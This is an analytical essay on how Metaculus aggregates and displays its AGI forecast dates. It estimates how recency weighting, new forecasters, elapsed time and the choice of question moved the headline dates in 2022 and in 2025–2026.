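The first three rows come from the lognormal curve, and the last comes directly from Metaculus's quartiles. A loss of confidence moves the date further than an equal gain, and the gap widens quickly. A two-year move later in the AGI date therefore reflects a smaller change in the crowd's opinion than a two-year move earlier.

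The general AI date is more sensitive to changes in opinion than the weakly general AI date. In July 2025, the quartiles on the weakly general question were 28 December 2025 and 9 May 2030, so one percentage point corresponds to about 0.6 months on the early side of the median and 1.4 months on the late side. A change of opinion that moves the weakly general date by three months would move the general AI date by about eight, based on the February 2025 curve. Someone comparing the two headline dates might think that the general AI forecasters had received much bigger news.

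At 2.4 months per percentage point, one day corresponds to about a seventieth of a point. In December 2024, Metaculus gave the median for weakly general AI to the minute, as 12:44 on 11 December 2026. It has since dropped the time of day, but it still shows the day for dates around 2030 and only the month and year for later dates.

### From a table to a single date

Until the end of August 2025, Metaculus's question pages showed the median with the quartiles in brackets, and a table repeated these figures and added the probability outside the range. By 30 October, the weakly general AI page showed a single date, labelled "Current estimate". A question about deaths in Gaza had the same label on a Metaculus list page that October, so the change wasn't specific to AGI. Metaculus' *News* has no headline about the change from September or October, although it announced smaller features, such as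 comments of the week.

Showing a single date looks like part of a longer plan. When Metaculus rewrote its site, its employee Sylvain Chevalier described a "Consumer view" that would be added alongside the existing "Forecaster view" and put more emphasis on the reasoning behind forecasts. By 2026 the site's code had both. It's likely that casual visitors now see the Consumer view and that the quartile table remains in the Forecaster view.

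Readers can still find the rest of the distribution without much effort:

- In Metaculus's lists of questions, the quartiles still appear in brackets. A Metaculus list from the second half of 2026 gave the general AI date with a range of 26 March 2028 to October 2036.
- The question page has a small chart. On Longterm Wiki's copy of the general AI page from February 2026, it runs from 2020 to 2079. By the lognormal stand-in, about 6% of the February 2025 probability would have been off its right-hand edge.
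- The forecasting interface, according to the Metaculus FAQ, includes the full table as well as the switch to the cumulative curve.

In October 2025, the weakly general AI page listed the general AI question in its sidebar with quartiles, but showed none next to its own date. Readers could therefore learn more about a forecast's uncertainty from a link to it than from the top of its own page.

Below the date, Metaculus now lists "key factors" that users have suggested, with votes on their impact. A newcomer could learn more from these than from quartiles, but several of the labels look reversed. In February 2026, the general AI page listed a Chinese war with Taiwan and AI companies failing to get funding as things that would make AGI come earlier, and in December both still had the label "Hastens". Another label, "Increases Uncertainty", now appears on one factor, but the page doesn't show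 how uncertain the forecast is alongside the date at the top.

A redesign proposed in May 2026 would partly restore the old display. *Question Page Redesign* (ncarazon, 2026) describes a Consumer view of date questions that would show the estimate, a range and a small picture of the distribution side by side, all changing as the reader moved along the timeline. In early December the general AI page still led with one date.

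### One date, three dates or a probability

A single date is easy to read and repeat, and people can follow it over the years without learning what a quartile is. Chevalier is right that forecasting sites put newcomers off. He writes that newcomers don't know what to do with a forecast of 75%, and a probability curve over 180 years is presumably even harder for them. Readers can also mistake the brackets for the spread of opinion among forecasters, as Ånestrand seems to have done.

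Median dates published at different times are harder to compare than they look. The median should drift later as years pass without AGI, and the same change of opinion moves it by different amounts depending on the height of the probability curve at the median. Chevalier also says that a point forecast alone leaves non-forecasters wanting more, though he wants to add the reasoning behind it.

The probability of AGI before a fixed year avoids some of these problems. On the February 2025 curve, it was about 49% for 2030 and about two thirds for 2035. The event stays the same from month to month, a percentage point is a fixed unit, and nobody has to assign a date to "never". But someone has to choose the year, and the choice can slant the message. For example, "a 49% chance before 2030" sounds more urgent than "a one in four chance that it takes until after April 2038". The year also goes out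 of date, so a chart of the probability of AGI before 2027 would be of little use by now.

Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that ordinary readers can use probabilities. The 2014 review *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* describes studies in which people who received well-calibrated probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. Earlier research had suggested that people understand frequencies ("3 times in 10") better than probabilities, but in a 2009 experiment people understood probabilities better.

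The review also covers experiments that compared positive with negative framing, frequencies with probabilities, and high with low probabilities. None of these differences mattered nearly as much as whether the presentation suited the decision people had to make, which in one experiment was whether to issue an advisory for winds above 20 knots. This favors the fixed-year format for anyone with a deadline. The official with the 2029 rules needs the chance of AGI before 2029, and can't work it out from a median. However, weather forecasters get feedback every day and their readers can learn from experience what a 30% chance of rain means, while AGI forecasts offer no such practice.

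The smooth curve Metaculus uses may not be the best way to show a whole distribution. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) reports that people read probabilities more accurately from quantile dot plots than from density curves. A quantile dot plot replaces the curve with a small number of dots, each representing the same probability. With 20 dots, the February 2025 forecast would have five before October 2026, five between then and April 2030, five more before April 2038 and five after. A reader could find the chance of AGI before April 2038 by counting 15 dots out of 20. The 1.7% chance of "never" is too small for its own dot, so it would still need a line of text.

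The redesign proposal calls the range a "confidence interval", a term that usually describes uncertainty about an estimate, such as an average, rather than about what will happen. According to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, 95% confidence intervals can mislead people more than 95% prediction intervals, which describe where the outcome itself is likely to fall. Metaculus's range is a prediction interval, but it covers only the middle 50% of the forecast, so someone used to 95% ranges would think AGI after April 2038 was a remote possibility when the forecast gives it a one in four chance.

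Writing "a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038" would prevent both misreadings. This is longer than a date but still fits in a headline box, and it makes clear that the percentages are chances of AGI, not shares of forecasters.

None of these experiments used AGI dates, so it's a guess that readers would do better with this sentence than with "15 April 2030". It wouldn't be hard to test. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026), a study of climate charts, asked participants to match a set of forecasts to one of several shapes, then tested how well they perceived the distribution at a single point in time and how far they thought the range extended. Metaculus could ask visitors similar questions after showing them either the single date or the three dates.

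## How far the method moved the AGI dates

The most direct way to measure how much the method matters would be to compare the Community Prediction, an unweighted aggregate and the Metaculus Prediction for the same AGI question on the same day. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Almost all the AGI dates that people have saved or quoted are Community Predictions.

| Aggregate | Known published AGI dates | Where Metaculus keeps the values |
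|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | Many, for both questions | Question pages, lists, data downloads |
| Unweighted aggregate | None | Aggregation Explorer, data downloads on request |
| Metaculus Prediction | None | The same, up to November 2024 |

Most visitors never saw the other two aggregates, so they couldn't record them. Some programmers may have saved daily values from the old data service before it changed in October 2024.

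A three-way comparison is possible only for dates before the retirement in November 2024. For the large moves of 2025 and 2026, readers can compare only the recency-weighted and unweighted aggregates.

We can't sensibly estimate what AGI date the Metaculus Prediction would have given, or even whether it would have been earlier or later than the community date. The formula is secret, and nobody has published whether forecasters with good track records expect AGI sooner or later than the rest.

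### Estimates for the general AI question

The effects of past dates and of new forecasters are easier to estimate, because they depend mainly on the shape of the pooled curve. Two curves from the general AI question are useful here. The February 2025 curve had its median in April 2030. The curve from about 30 October 2025 had its median in June 2033, with quartiles of 13 October 2028 and June 2045.

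A lognormal curve again approximates the real one, and it fits the October figures almost perfectly. Measured from the end of that month, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile are 2.9, 7.6 and 19.6 years away, each about 2.6 times the one before.

Suppose first that part of the pooled probability lies on dates that have already passed, and that we remove it and scale up the rest. The median would move later by this much:

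| Probability removed from past dates | February 2025 curve | October 2025 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 months | 3 months |
| 5 points | 6 months | 8 months |
| 10 points | 13 months | 18 months |

These estimates assume that no existing system already met the criteria, and they correct the pooled curve, not each forecaster's curve. They also depend on the lognormal shape near the median. If we use the average slopes between the median and the quartiles instead, removing five points from the October curve could move the date by 6 to 14 months.

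We don't know how many percentage points of probability the real curves put on dates that had already passed on those two days. Two points would be a minor error for a date in the 2030s. Ten would be serious, but the total could only be that high if many recent forecasters had left their curves uncorrected.

The second estimate is for new forecasters who expect AGI sooner. It assumes:

- The question has 1,900 standing forecasts, including the new ones.
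- The earlier forecasts, combined, have the October 2025 shape under either set of weights.
- The new forecasters' median is June 2028, five years earlier, and their curve has the same proportions as the old one.
- Nobody else updates.

The proportions matter because moving the October curve five years earlier would put more than a quarter of its probability in the past. The same shift would have put the February curve's median only weeks away.

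| New forecasters | Date moves earlier, recency weights | Date moves earlier, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 months | 2 weeks |
| 44 | 2 years 7 months | 2 months |
| 100 | 4 years | 5 months |

The 44 new forecasters, with 40% of the weight, would move the Community Prediction from June 2033 to November 2030. With equal weights, the date would move only to April 2033. Recency weighting makes their effect about 15 times as large, which improves the forecast only if they know something the others missed.

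The effect fades if later forecasters disagree with the 44. If 100 more people forecast after them and hold the old view, the 44 would have about 13% of the weight, and the date would return to July 2032. A reader who saw only the headline date might think the crowd had changed its mind twice, although no individual had changed their mind.

### The jump in spring 2022

In spring 2022, the date on one of the AGI questions moved about six years earlier, to 2036, soon after several striking AI papers came out. This was almost certainly the weakly general question, since a forum commenter described its criteria as four tasks that AI had almost solved.

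While the date was falling, another commenter pointed out that Metaculus's weighting could make it move quickly. With 298 forecasters on the question, about 18 new forecasts could change the Community Prediction substantially. Almost that many had come in over the past week, and the median had moved from 2043 to 2039.

We can estimate how different those forecasts needed to be. The commenter put the 30th percentile eight years away, in 2030, so the curve rose by 20 percentage points between 2030 and 2039, or about 2.2 points a year. If the earlier forecasts had the same slope around their median of 2043, they would have given AGI about a 41% chance of arriving before 2039.

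The newest 17 of the 298 forecasts carry 41% of the weight. To bring the pooled median to 2039, they would have had to average a 63% chance of AGI by then, which is higher than the rest of the crowd's average but not extreme. With equal weights, the same 17 forecasts would have moved the date by only about half a year.

The weighting therefore explains how so few forecasts could move the date by four years in a week, but not why those forecasts were earlier or whether they came from new people.

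The number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in about a month, and some 60 of the newcomers arrived within a few days. Forum readers suspected that this change in the crowd caused part of the fall. The papers had received a lot of attention on forums where many people worry about AI, and the newcomers they drew to the question may have expected AGI sooner than earlier forecasters did.

If no existing forecaster updated during that month, the 70 newcomers held 87% of the weight by the end of it. Assuming the same slope, the earlier forecasts implied about a 37% chance of AGI before 2036, so the newcomers needed to give it only a 52% chance to move the median from 2042 to 2036. With equal weights, they would have fallen just short of moving it that far even if all 70 had been certain that AGI would arrive before 2036.

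But changed opinions explain the fall just as well. Suppose 70 existing forecasters also updated during the month, evenly mixed in time with the newcomers. Each group would then have had about 49% of the weight. If the newcomers shared the crowd's old view and the existing forecasters who updated gave about a 64% chance of AGI by 2036, the date would still have reached 2036.

With the individual forecasts, someone could separate the two explanations. Pick a fixed date, such as 1 January 2036. Let *B* be the pooled probability of AGI by that date before the jump, and let *Fᵢ* and *wᵢ* be each forecaster's own probability and share of the weight. A prime marks the values after the jump. The change in the pooled probability is the sum of three parts:

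- **Changed opinions:** Σ *wᵢ′*(*Fᵢ′* − *Fᵢ*), over the existing forecasters.
- **New participants:** Σ *wⱼ′*(*Fⱼ′* − *B*), over the newcomers.
- **Changed weights:** Σ (*wᵢ′* − *wᵢ*)(*Fᵢ* − *B*), over the existing forecasters.

The second part accounts for the whole 13-point rise in the first scenario, and the first part accounts for all of it in the other. The third part is zero in both because the existing forecasters all started with the same view. In a real crowd, someone who reaffirms an unusually early date raises the third part without changing their mind.

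Forum readers asked for roughly this breakdown in 2022, and nobody seems to have published it. The number of forecasters can't replace the breakdown, because it rises when someone joins but not when an existing forecaster updates.

The community date was 2032 in both August and November 2020, rose to 2047 by October 2021, and fell to 2036 in 2022, still later than it had been in 2020. Treating the 2022 fall as a measure of AI progress doesn't explain the earlier 15-year rise, because AI was improving then too.

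### The dates since early 2025

Readers can piece together the Community Prediction's history for 2025 and 2026 from Metaculus's pages and from copies such as Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The gap in the fourth column is the time between the two dates.

| When | General AI | Weakly general AI | Gap | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | | 11 Dec 2026 | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | 4 Apr 2030 | | | Metaculus |
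| July 2025 | | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | | 19 Apr 2027 | | Metaculus |
| About 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 17 Oct 2027 | 68 months | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | Sept 2032 | | | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 March 2026 | Aug 2032 | 11 Apr 2028 | 52 months | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | Feb 2033 | 23 June 2028 | 56 months | Metaculus |
| By October 2026 | 8 Nov 2030 | 3 Sept 2027 | 38 months | Metaculus |
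| Early December 2026 | 15 Apr 2030 | | | Metaculus |

The general AI date moved 38 months later between February and October 2025. Part of that shift should have happened even without bad news for AI. On the lognormal version of the February curve, about 10% of the probability lay before 30 October. If forecasters had changed nothing except to remove that probability as the months passed, the median would have moved about 13 months later, to May 2031.

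The other 25 months need a different explanation. They correspond to a drop of about eight percentage points in the chance of AGI before June 2033. A modest change in opinion or in who was forecasting would be enough to cause that drop.

The number of forecasters on the question grew from 1,499 in February to about 1,800 at the end of October. If no existing forecaster had updated in between, the 300 or so newcomers would have held about 97% of the weight. In that extreme case, the April 2030 and June 2033 dates would come from two almost entirely different groups. Existing forecasters certainly made some updates, but the published totals don't show how many.

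An unweighted aggregate might have moved far less. Suppose none of the 1,499 earlier forecasters updated, their forecasts averaged out to the February curve, and the 300 newcomers' forecasts averaged out to the October curve. With equal weights, the date would have moved six months later, to October 2030, instead of 38 months later.

The first two assumptions are generous. Many of the 1,499 forecasters made their predictions years earlier, when AGI dates were often much later, so an unweighted aggregate may not have started anywhere near April 2030. The estimate is better evidence of how far the date moved than of the date itself. If many existing forecasters updated, the unweighted date would have moved further.

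The passage of time alone could explain most of the 12-month delay in the weakly general question's median between August 2025 and 20 March 2026. In August, a quarter of the probability lay before 9 January 2026. Removing that quarter once the date had passed would move the median about a year later, if the later half of the curve was roughly lognormal. Forecasters may have changed their minds in both directions during those months, but the later median is little evidence that they had become more pessimistic about AI.

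The move to an earlier date in 2026 is harder to attribute to the passage of time, which should have pushed the date later. From June to early December, the general AI date moved 34 months earlier, from February 2033 to 15 April 2030. Most of this shift had happened by October, when the lower quartile was 12 months earlier than in June and the upper quartile was 56 months earlier.

The weakly general date moved about ten months earlier between June and the October listing. Three months on that question correspond to about eight on the general AI question, so the general AI date should have moved about 26 months earlier. It moved 27. Opinion seems to have shifted by a similar amount on both questions, though the rule is too rough to expect such a close match.

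Newcomers could still have produced much of the fall. The general AI page listed about 1,800 forecasters in March and 1,900 in December, but these counts are rounded, so the true increase could be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly 200. A hundred newcomers whose median was five years earlier than everyone else's could have moved the date by four years. If the increase was close to zero, existing forecasters must have done most of the updating.

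In December, the list of key factors on the Metaculus page included a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, with the label "Hastens". The forecast, published on 10 November 2026, predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. It may have contributed to the last seven months of the fall in the community date, from 8 November 2030 to 15 April 2030, but it came too late to have caused the first 27 months.

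### Did a change of method coincide with a move?

On 18 June 2025, Metaculus announced *Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal*. The announcement came between the readings that put AGI in April 2030 and June 2033. If auto-withdrawal removed many old forecasts of early AGI, it would have moved the community date later.

Withdrawn forecasts are unlikely to explain a move of 38 months. The default limit before withdrawal on the general AI question is about 18 years. Even if Metaculus had withdrawn all but the newest 300 forecasts, losing the others' small share of the weight could have changed the pooled probability at the median by at most about 1.5 points, or around four months on the February curve. The smaller crowd's weights would also have favored the newest forecasts more steeply, which could have moved the date further if the very newest forecasters held unusual views.

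The weakly general question has readings closer to the announcement. Its date was 11 December 2026 in the winter before the announcement, 2 May 2027 in July and 19 April 2027 in August. It then moved to October 2027 between August and the end of October, more than two months after the announcement. This doesn't look like a sudden change on 18 June, but it doesn't rule out a delayed effect.

The weakly general page also switched to a single "Current estimate" during those same two months. The new label by itself wouldn't have moved the median. Metaculus could have changed the calculation at the same time, but there's no sign that it did.

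Retiring the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024 can't have moved the Community Prediction directly, because the two were separate. It could have had a small indirect effect if some forecasters had been copying the retired aggregate. No known change of method coincides with the fall in the second half of 2026.

A good test of whether the method moved the AGI dates is whether unrelated questions moved too. If a change in how Metaculus combines forecasts was responsible, dates for Mars landings and new vaccines should have jumped on the same day. If only AI questions moved, news about AI or a change in who was forecasting on them would be a more likely cause.

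### The gap between the two questions

On about 30 October 2025, the weakly general question showed 17 October 2027 and the general AI question showed June 2033, 68 months later. This gap is larger than any move in the general AI date since February 2025, and more than twice the estimated effect of adding 44 new forecasters whose median date was five years earlier. The choice of question can therefore affect a quoted "Metaculus AGI date" more than any of these changes in the crowd.

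Both dates come from the same kind of aggregate, so the aggregation method alone doesn't create the gap between them. The general AI question has harder criteria, which should make its date later, and its curve is flatter, so the same difference in probability covers more months. On the lognormal version of the October curve, the chance of general AI by 17 October 2027 was about 17%, compared with 50% for weakly general AI.

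The forecasters are different too. The October page listed about 1,700 people on the weakly general question and 1,800 on the general one, but didn't show how many had forecast on both. Even if the overlap was large, the newest 60 or so forecasts on each question carry half the weight, and these could come from two separate groups because someone who updates one forecast may forget the other.

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent* raised this problem when the two dates were 14 April 2026 and 26 January 2031, about 57 months apart. A third Metaculus question was about the number of months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and its median was only 25.8. Superintelligence would normally arrive with or after general AI, so one would expect a wait of about 57 months or more. The post's author, though, believed that the third question used the same definition of strong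 AI as the general AI question.

Commenters suggested that different people had answered the questions, or that some had forgotten to update their forecasts. One pointed out that the answers could differ even if every forecaster was consistent, because the median of a difference needn't equal the difference between two medians.

For example, suppose someone considers three scenarios equally likely:

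| Scenario | Weakly general AI | General AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Slow finish | 2028 | 2036 | 8 years |
| Late start | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median dates, 2028 and 2036, are eight years apart, but the median wait is one year because the wait is short in two of the three scenarios.

The later figures also suggest that subtracting one date from the other is a poor measure of the wait the crowd expects. Between October 2025 and the listing from the second half of 2026, the gap between the dates shrank from 68 months to 38. The median answer to the direct question fell only from the 32.8 months Metaculus showed in October 2025 to 28.1. At the time of the later listing, that question had only 357 forecasters, and the middle half of its probability ran from about 8 months to nearly 10 years.
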